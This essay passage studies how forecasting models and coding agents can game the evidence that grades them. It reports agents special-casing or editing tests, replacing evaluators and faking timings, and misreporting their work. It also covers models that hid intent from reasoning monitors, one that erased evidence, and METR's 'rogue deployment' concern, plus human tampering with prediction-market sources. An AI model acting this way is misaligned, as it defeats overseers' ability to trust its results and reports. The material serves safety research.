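In market training, the resolver takes the place of the human who labels the videos. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance and a resolver that errs one time in ten, the chance of a Yes resolution was 66%. A forecast of 70% then has an expected Brier score of 0.2260, compared with 0.2244 for a forecast of 66%. Training would have difficulty picking up such a small difference. But suppose an event has plainly happened, and there is an 80% chance that the resolver will rule No because of the contract's wording. A forecast of 100% then has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%. Disputed questions therefore strongly reward a model for learning how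 the resolver reads contracts and which sources it trusts.

A trader would want exactly that skill, but an official who took the 20% as the chance that the event had happened would be badly misled, and couldn't tell from the number alone which question the forecaster was answering.

The problem remains when news articles, rather than markets, settle the questions. Chandak and colleagues checked their labels by giving another model each question with its source article, and that model reached the same answer 95% of the time. This shows that the labels usually match the articles, but if an article is wrong, a wrong label can still pass the check.

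Researchers have found it hard to design training that favors the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but show that a bad reporter could earn the reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video. This would make its answers vary without making them true.

### The reward for certainty

A forecaster that can influence how a question resolves can use that influence to improve its score. If its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, its expected Brier score on a question is p(1 − p), where p is its forecast and lower scores are better. At 50%, this is 0.25. If the forecaster changes the record so that a Yes resolution becomes 95% likely, and then forecasts 95%, its expected score falls to 0.0475. It gets the same score by making Yes 5%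 likely and forecasting 5%, so it can gain from pushing the resolution either way, unlike a trader who holds Yes shares and gains only from a Yes.

A forecaster that starts at 50% has to change its forecast as well as the record, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the forecast always matches the chance, moving the chance from 50% to 55% improves the expected score by only 0.0025, while moving it from 80% to 85% improves it by 0.0325. Moving it from 80% down to 75% makes the score worse. A forecaster with limited influence therefore does best by making likely resolutions even likelier, for instance by asking a source to confirm a story that the forecaster already expects to be true. Changing the event, tampering with the evidence and swaying the resolver all improve the score equally if they have the same effect on the resolution.

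Publishing a forecast can itself change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's way of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adjusted their behavior.

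Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked what a forecaster would do if it took into account how its forecasts affect outcomes. They call a forecast honest, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is published. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the assumed formula for how readers react, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts.

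Under the Brier score, the 60% forecast has an expected score of 0.24, while the 10% and 90% forecasts each have one of 0.09. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer 10% over 90%, although the bank would be better off with 10%. The AI gets its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which overstates the danger and causes most of it. The formula puts the real chance of a run after that announcement at 94.6%.

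Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which some other forecast beats an honest one. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme. In simulations of Yes-or-No and five-way questions, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For Yes-or-No questions, a specially built scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but it must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

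Sometimes there is no honest forecast to give, because any forecast would make itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a simplified epidemic in which officials act only if the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%, and their action always prevents it. A wave therefore follows any forecast of 50% or lower and never follows a higher one. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one for what happens if officials act and one for what happens if they don't. Both can be right, provided the forecasts affect the epidemic only through the officials' decision.

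### Settled questions and live agents

These incentives affect training only if the model's actions can still change the label, the answer the developer scores it against. In the studies by Turtel, Chandak and Afifi and their colleagues, the answers already existed when training began. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests trading agents by replaying recorded market data, so they can't change how a past contract resolved either.

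Oesterheld and colleagues show that holding the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast also removes the incentive to steer. If a developer repeatedly publishes the new forecast and collects new outcomes, the forecasts can settle on an honest value. In the bank example, a forecast that starts above 60% moves toward 90%, and one that starts below 60% moves toward 10%, so the bank may still end up with the bad outcome, but only because of where the forecast started.

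A model trained on settled questions can't change the answers, but it may be able to find them instead of forecasting. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions their software selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to rely on the leaked answers. To prevent leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages dated after the cutoff, and had a language model check the remaining results for hints of the outcome.

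FutureWorld's questions are still open when the agent acts. Its agents could search but had no tools for posting, trading or writing to anyone, so they had no obvious way to affect an outcome such as the temperature in Dallas, or the published reading of it. With such tools, training could directly reinforce actions that influence the result, because the system makes four attempts at each question, stores the actions in each attempt along with the forecast, and later assigns one reward to the whole attempt.

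Suppose that in one of four attempts at a question, the agent persuades a source to publish a statement that makes a Yes resolution 95% likely, and then forecasts 95%. In the other three attempts, it doesn't know about the statement and forecasts 50%. All four forecasts are scored against the same resolution, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 and the others 0.25, where lower is better. Training would tend to reinforce persuading the source along with making the forecast, and the developer would see only an improving Brier score.

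Even when each reward depends only on the immediate result, the way developers select models can bring back the incentive to shape the evidence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave simple learners two random numbers to predict, both of which averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the learners made the intended predictions. The researchers then ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Under this selection, learners often predicted more than 0.5, because those that did so had easier predictions to make later.

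Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish an incentive that is present from one that a training method reveals to the learner. A developer who keeps whichever forecaster scored best over the past month selects in a similar way. To stop learners from benefiting from their own influence, the researchers moved them between separate copies of the environment. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news-recommendation system. Forecasters of real events all share one world, so a developer could at most move them between topics.

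There appears to be no published case of a trained forecaster influencing how its own questions resolved. This is weak evidence about what such a forecaster would do with the opportunity, since most of these systems trained on questions that were already settled and FutureWorld's agents could only search.

### When the label is a market price

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Five times out of six, a forecaster who gives a die no chance of landing on six will score better than one who gives the correct probability of 1 in 6. Training can average out this noise, but it takes many questions. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tried using the current market price as the label instead of the outcome.

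Levy first tested the effect of noise on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the correct answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so that 30 became 100 three times in ten. After training, the first copy answered about 75% of the problems correctly and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for correct formatting, got about 67.5%, so the noisy labels did not help and may have done harm.

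Levy then trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on prices from Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded markets. The reward was negative cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, where higher is better. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. These scores measure agreement with the market, which only the small model had been trained to do. The trained models were also still easy to mislead. When a summary misdescribed what had followed a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, one model gave a 100% chance that the ceasefire had been broken, while the market price implied 0.6%.

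The evidence that prices make better labels than outcomes is weaker than it looks. Models that Levy trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. But in a note added in October 2026, Levy says that these experiments divided rewards by their spread, the step that Turtel and colleagues had removed, and that this weakens the results. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but they can have errors too, for instance when traders copy one another or when few people are trading.

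A price is also a forecast of the resolution, so a model trained on prices learns the traders' expectations about the resolver's mistakes. When the price is used as a label, an agent may also have an incentive to move it, because doing so would directly change the agent's grade. The leap-year coding task had no equivalent of moving a market price. A live agent with a trading account might be able to do this, but Levy's models couldn't because they trained on prices collected beforehand.

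What such an agent would gain depends on the reward formula. If the reward is based on the squared difference between forecast and price, a perfect match carries no penalty at any price, so the agent benefits from moving the price to its forecast. Under cross-entropy, a perfect match still carries a penalty of 0.69 at 50 cents but only 0.20 at 95 cents, so the agent does best by driving the price to an extreme and forecasting it. A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, subtracts the penalty that remains at a perfect match. This would remove the reward for extreme prices, but not the reward for making the price match the forecast.

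Changing a price can also be quicker than changing a resolution that is months away, because the new price has to last only until the developer records it. Other traders can profit by trading against a false price, so maintaining one costs more in a busy market than in a quiet one. A developer who trains on prices could therefore exclude thinly traded markets, as Levy did when choosing markets, and average the price over several days instead of using a single reading.

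## Have AI agents been seen shaping the evidence that grades them?

Levy's models could not move the prices used to grade them. A coding agent often has access to the tests that grade it, because they sit in the same folder as the code it is writing. Most of the evidence about what AI systems do with such access therefore comes from programming.

Early researchers staged the tampering instead of training an AI to do it. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets, one of which turns the diamond in the vault into thousands of short Python programs. In each program, a robber and a protector act on the vault. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything inside, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In the difficult cases, all three readings are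 good but the diamond is gone. For example, a rock of the same hardness may lie in its place while other lines of code set what the vault reports about its shine and contents. Taking three measurements gives little extra protection when the same code can alter all of them.

The researchers tried to train models to tell these cases from those where the diamond was really there. The training data included simple programs, where the measurements were always right, and harder ones without the true answers. The methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers had created the false readings themselves, for instance with hand-written code templates or by asking GPT-4 for stories in which an AI deceives its auditors. No AI in the study had learned to tamper, but within two years a leading model was doing much the same thing unprompted.

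*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that models occasionally rewrote their own reward functions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Researchers have since found wider misbehavior in models that learned to cheat in realistic coding environments. Later studies have also examined the related risk that coding agents misreport their own work.

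### Gaming a weak check

METR, an organization that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out at about 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, although the tasks may also have been harder.

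These counts are probably too low. METR found some cases by inspecting unusually high scores and others by having a second model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on another model's runs, both caught the same two cases, but the first method missed two others and the second missed one. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so it presumably learned the behavior in training. METR paid human testers for high scores on the same kinds of tasks and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

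It is often hard to say what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem, as Ozer and Nti later did, by making honest success impossible. It used a language model to alter the tests in existing programming tasks. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the other, two tests expect different answers to the same input. Agents were told that the specification took priority over the tests, so an agent that passed must have cheated.

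In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the simpler half of these tasks, in which an agent writes a single function. The table shows how often the models passed.

| Model | Study | Task | One wrong test | Contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | Repair a multi-file project | 76% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues | Write one function | 2.9% | 1% |
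| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ghosh | Write one function | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ghosh | Write one function | 5.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ghosh | Write one function | 3.3% | 0% |

The two studies used different instructions and tools, so the table doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 is worse than GPT-5. Even within one study, GPT-5's rate varied from 1% to 76%. The zeros for the Claude models also don't prove that they held back from cheating. In Ghosh's study, every cheat was code that returned the expected wrong answer for one particular input. Such code can't satisfy two tests that expect different answers to the same input.

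Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the tasks with one wrong test but never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, so a model's cheating rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

How often models cheat depends partly on the wording of their instructions. On single functions with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. Instructions to stop and explain any flawed test cut that rate to 1%. A similar change cut o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Stricter wording had much less effect on multi-file projects, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

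When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop work, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Ozer and Nti's agents stopped cheating once the instructions made an honest failure acceptable.

Ghosh tested the effect of adding a single sentence to the instructions. With no added sentence, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when told that a person would review the work, and on 6 when told only "This session is recorded." The sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced this to 1. Success on solvable tasks hardly changed, but 30 such tasks are too few to rule out a small drop.

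The last sentence mentions no observer, so fear of being caught can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Cheating did not rise, and Sonnet did not use that tool for any of the remaining cheats.

Instructions had much less effect in METR's 2025 tests. Asking o3 to solve one task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. The model still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs for each wording, and in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with real research. Newer models may respond better to instructions, but METR's task was also quite different from writing a single function.

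Agents sometimes cheat before any honest attempt has failed. In Ghosh's runs, 16 of the 55 cheats were in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any test. Repeated test failures predicted cheating no better than chance. The agents could read the tests, so they could see the contradiction at once.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a different pattern on real bugs, whose difficulty becomes clear only gradually. Nine models worked on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had removed the published fixes and cut off the network, but nearly every model still looked for an existing answer, usually after getting stuck on an honest attempt. Models rarely did this on easy problems.

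Gui's count includes some searches of the machine that an engineer might make for innocent reasons. Gui believes models learned the habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, but the study observed only finished models and had no access to their training.

### Altering the record

Some agents cheat by editing the tests, which changes the evidence itself, rather than by special-casing their code to pass. Zhong and colleagues classified how models cheated on multi-file projects with contradictory tests. Editing the tests, which the instructions prohibited, made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of these tasks, so it edited the tests on roughly four in ten.

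OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some changed how the program compares two values, so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one. METR saw o3 do the same on a different task. This resembles the trick in the vault programs, where the code changes the reported measurement. In another run, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always returned a perfect score, attacking the resolver as well as the record. On a task that rewarded fast code, it returned an answer the grader had already computed and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed to take almost no time.

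Making the tests read-only prevents agents from editing them but leaves the other methods available. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but it made the agents worse at solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. *Multi-step SWE* separates the grader from the agent by running the agent's code under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected answers. Its developers also attacked their own graders before using them.

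Checking only the final files can miss an edit that was later undone. None of the cheats in Ghosh's study left an edited test in the final files. But a log kept outside the agents' reach showed three runs in which Sonnet edited the faulty test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original. Only one of these runs ended in a cheat. Temporarily disabling a bad test is a reasonable way to find out whether the rest of a program works, so the log doesn't show why Sonnet made the edits.

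Agents seem to tamper with logs of their own conduct much less often than with tests. Ghosh ran Sonnet 40 times in a setting where it could edit the transcript that a reviewer would read. Sonnet never opened the file, even in the half of the runs where it was told the file's location, though the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. A separate demonstration with scripted agents showed that such an edit could mislead a judge that relied on the agent's copy of the transcript.

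A more troubling case comes from a 2026 METR study described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. An internal OpenAI model ignored instructions to use particular software for a task and added code that erased the evidence of how it had reached its result. An Anthropic agent in the same study cheated despite instructions not to. These are single incidents, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

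METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

### What agents report afterwards

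Agents usually recognize that they are cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Ozer and Nti examined 467 cheating runs by five models, and in 454 of them the model recognized in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted.

Far fewer runs clearly reported this. Only 259 of the 467 reports disclosed the problem even partly, and some of those mentioned the unusual behavior without saying that it broke the specification. In one run, Qwen3.7-Plus edited a word-counting test, reasoning that a human auditor would understand because the test was wrong, and then submitted no report.

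The Claude models in Ghosh's study admitted the special case in all 55 of their final reports on cheating runs. Ghosh requested a report after each run, telling the model to cover what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they had written no visible text.

The gap between 259 out of 467 and 55 out of 55 may be due to differences between the models, since at least four of the five models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's study came from other developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

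The gap may also come from the prompt, because one that invites disclosure is likely to get more of it. A person checked Ghosh's labels for these reports, so the result is unlikely to be a scoring mistake.

A log of actions can also make an agent look more dishonest than it is. In an early pilot with a small Qwen model, Ghosh's log showed that the agent declared an impossible task done in 13 of 36 runs. In all 13, the agent explained in its report what it had done, for instance that it had "fixed" a test it thought was wrong.

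Some false reports are careless and temporary. In 5 of the 40 runs with an editable transcript, Sonnet hadn't yet run the tests when it wrote a report saying they had passed. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before finishing. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that task gaming tends to occur alongside other bad habits, such as overconfident answers about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain this, but so could a shared cause such as the developer's priorities.

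### Whether cheating spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to game tests may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to Ghosh's summary, reward hacks learned in real production coding environments could generalize to broader misbehavior.

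*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Training in environments without loopholes reduced the problem. So did inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hack so that the model doesn't learn it as disobedience. The researchers also tried to implant a protective belief by training the model on invented documents. In tests, the model appeared to have adopted the belief, but the misbehavior spread anyway.

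Training models on minor cheating can also lead to more serious cheating. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on reward hacks that did little harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it would cause serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training on hacks in unsupervised tasks also made models more willing to evade oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models generalized less far than the labels "minor" and "serious" suggest.

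### Penalizing what the developer can see

METR warned in 2025 that penalizing detected cheating also rewards cheating the detector misses, and suggested using detections to repair the scoring program instead. Ghosh cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. With too much training against the monitor, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

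Google has since found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and formed no part of any production model, and terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for those terms would have concluded that the problem was going away.

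In the solutions themselves, however, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to vocabulary, so the number of openly discussed hacks may have fallen much less. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks in a given number of attempts at the start, and that hacks grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them. It would then produce 126 hacks at the end. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed hacks would fall only from 89 to 80.

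Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty affected the hacking itself, which might have increased during training anyway. The model also need not have intended to conceal anything. If attempts that contain certain words receive less reward, training makes those words rarer, whatever the model is doing.

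Google gives this case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, but avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers) describes training a small model on puzzles with a penalty for using certain words in its final answer. The penalty never applied to the reasoning directly, but it could still make the reasoning less revealing. One likely cause is that the answer follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that avoids a word tends to produce answers that avoid it too, and training reinforces both.

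A penalty can also make a model's self-reports much less useful as evidence by raising the cheating scores they give to honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) compared a penalty based on a model's own report of cheating with one based on a detector trained on observed behavior. Both reduced cheating to about 1% of attempts. With a lighter penalty early in training, the self-report separated cheats from honest, successful solutions well, with average cheating scores of 0.69 and 0.06. But by the end of training, it gave the honest solutions an average score of 0.37, which reduced their reward by 0.75 units, while the other detector gave them almost no penalty.

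### Training models to confess

OpenAI addresses this problem by trying to ensure that a model loses no reward for reporting honestly. In work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), a model first answers as usual, then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and gains more by admitting that it cheated. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the method had low false negative rates, meaning that the confessions seldom missed misbehavior.

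Confession training improves the evidence but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because cheating still earns reward. If a developer used confessions to reduce the reward for the answer, the model would again have an incentive not to confess. Developers can avoid this by using confessions to find and fix faulty tests, which is close to what METR recommended.

In Ghosh's results, the Claude models admitted every cheat when asked, which suggests that some models need little training to confess. But those models faced no penalty for confessing, and a model that has learned to expect one might behave differently.

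*Split Personality Training* also raises the concern that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its tasks, because it changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work. It instead proposes training a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays switched off while the main model works, so training it can't affect the main model's behavior.

Both approaches depend on the model recognizing what it did wrong. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably judged that its hacks were what the user wanted. A model in that position could write a sincere confession that left out the hack. The developer also has to decide which confessions to reward as honest, and can do this reliably only for misbehavior that some other check can find.

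## What happens when one named source settles the question?

A developer who can't rely on a model's account of its own work can base the reward on an outside source. Many prediction markets settle contracts this way. Whoever writes the contract names a source in advance, such as a map, a weather station or a price feed, and the resolver follows it mechanically. This is quick and cheap, and traders know where to look for the answer, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the source is right.

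Relying on one named source can go wrong even when nobody cheats. In *Augur*, their design for a blockchain prediction market, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018) describe a 2006 contract on whether North Korea would, by the end of July, fire a missile that landed outside its airspace. North Korea did so on July 5, and news media around the world reported it. But the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given any, so the exchange ruled that the conditions had not been met.

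In that case the source was only silent. A trader who can influence the source may find it easier to change what it reports than to predict it.

### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket has used the map to settle bets on the war. One bet was on whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. Its trading volume was about $1.3 million, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025).

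Someone then edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. The market resolved Yes, and the advance disappeared from the map, as 404 Media reported in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Some winners made as much as 33,000%, a return that would turn $300 into almost $100,000.

ISW confirmed on November 17 that the edit was unauthorized and that it had removed it before the next day's work began. Its statement did not mention betting. The exact time of the edit is uncertain because 404 Media puts it just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, while ISW refers to the night of November 15–16 in US Eastern time, which began about twelve hours later.

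Less is known about who did it and why. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on November 18, and an unnamed source indicated that ISW had fired the person. ISW has not confirmed this. It is natural to infer from the timing that the editor was trying to settle a bet, but this is still an inference. Some traders also suspect an earlier ISW edit, which showed Russia taking a railway in Kupiansk just before another market resolved. Two rival maps showed no such advance, but mapmakers can honestly disagree about a war, so this is much weaker evidence.

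The Myrnohrad edit is a clear case of evidence tampering. The edit reflected no troop movement, and the resolver read the map correctly. ISW had never agreed to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps. It drew them for officials and journalists, who would hardly notice an error that lasted one night, but that was long enough to settle the traders' bets.

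### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket settled its contracts on Paris's daily high temperature using a single weather station, which the national forecaster, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 15, 2026, the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. That evening it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar spike had occurred on the evening of April 6. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in bets, with more than double the usual volume on each day's contract.

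One trader staked $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398, as NPR reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Insurance Journal describes a bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. If all of the profit came from that bet, the trader paid slightly more than half a cent per share, which implies a probability of about 1 in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than a month old that made a profit of nearly $14,000 from $735 on April 6.

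There is good evidence that someone tampered with the station. No other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. Météo-France said it filed a police complaint based on "physical findings" on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. The method is unknown. The popular story about a hair dryer began as speculation on online forums, although the meteorologist Ruben Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough.

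A winning bet does not prove that the bettor caused the spike. A trader watching the station's readings could have seen it and bought cheap shares before anyone else reacted. Press accounts also differ on details. Euronews (2026) dates the second spike to April 19, the day Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

The complaint went to the airport police, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reported that an investigation was under way. No arrest or charge appears to have been publicly reported since. On July 16, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, but on other grounds. The ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) states that it had been examining the site since November 2024 as a possible unauthorized gambling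 service. Polymarket announced in August that it was contesting the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

People have cheated on weather bets for at least 150 years. The historian Jamie Pietruska gives examples in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*. In 1871, the New York Times described speculators who blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature. Others altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspapers, so the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures. That rule guarded against tampering during delivery, but not against blocked pipes or bribed officials.

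The airport case also endangered people who had nothing to do with the bet, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's readings for takeoffs and landings.

### The threatened journalist

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian ballistic missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. Nobody was hurt. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about the date of an Iranian strike on Israel. Intercepted missiles did not count, so Fabian's report that a warhead had hit the ground meant that some traders would lose.

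Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) quotes Fabian's account of what followed. Strangers first politely suggested that the report was inaccurate. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian seemed to agree to change it. An acquaintance of another journalist asked that journalist to persuade Fabian to change the report, admitted to having a bet on the market, and offered a share of the winnings. Then a man calling himself Haim gave Fabian until one in the morning on March 15 to correct the story. Haim claimed he stood to lose $900,000 and threatened to spend at least that much to have Fabian killed.

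Fabian did not change the report. His account is the source for the messages, the senders' names may be false, and the $900,000 figure comes from Haim. The acquaintance's admission is the clearest evidence linking the campaign to the market.

A source can come under pressure even if the contract doesn't name it, as long as traders believe its report will decide the outcome. Fabian was much easier to reach than a guarded instrument, because reporters publish under their own names and want strangers to contact them. The record stayed unchanged because one person refused to give in, and contract writers can't count on that.

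### Five minutes of Bitcoin

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A new contract opens every five minutes. The price comes from an oracle called Chainlink, which combines trades from many exchanges. A trader who holds "up" shares can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and push the price above where it started.

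*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models this as a short game. First, either a manipulator or an ordinary bettor buys the contract. Then a Bitcoin order arrives, either from a trader who knows Bitcoin's true value or from one who buys or sells at random. A last Bitcoin order arrives just before the close. If the manipulator bought the contract, only she can place this order. Dealers see every order but not who sent it, and they set the price at their best estimate of Bitcoin's value. The contract settles on that price plus a small random error.

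For example, suppose Bitcoin is equally likely to be worth 50 cents more or 50 cents less than its opening price, and informed traders place 40% of ordinary orders. If the first order is a sale, dealers lower their estimate to 20 cents below the opening price, and an "up" share is about to pay nothing. The manipulator, who holds one of these shares, now buys Bitcoin. If dealers don't suspect her, they treat her order as a possible sign of good news and raise their estimate back to the opening price. Her share is then worth 50 cents, because it has an even chance of paying $1. She overpaid for the Bitcoin by 20 cents on average, so her purchase gains her 30 cents overall.

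Pushing is less profitable when dealers suspect it. If they think that one contract buyer in ten is a manipulator, her purchase raises their estimate only to about 4 cents below the opening price. With a random error of up to 10 cents either way, the push gains her only 13 cents. If they think that one buyer in two is a manipulator, she gains nothing. She therefore does best to manipulate only some of the time.

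The model also shows why honest bettors lose. Once anyone has bought an "up" share, dealers give less weight to a late Bitcoin purchase because it may be an attempt to push up the price, so genuine good news raises the closing price by less. The manipulator can make up for this by pushing the price, but an ordinary bettor can't. The closing price also becomes less informative about Bitcoin's value.

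Dai and colleagues then looked for attempts to push the price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows when the contract was priced near even and a small push was most likely to matter. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should last.

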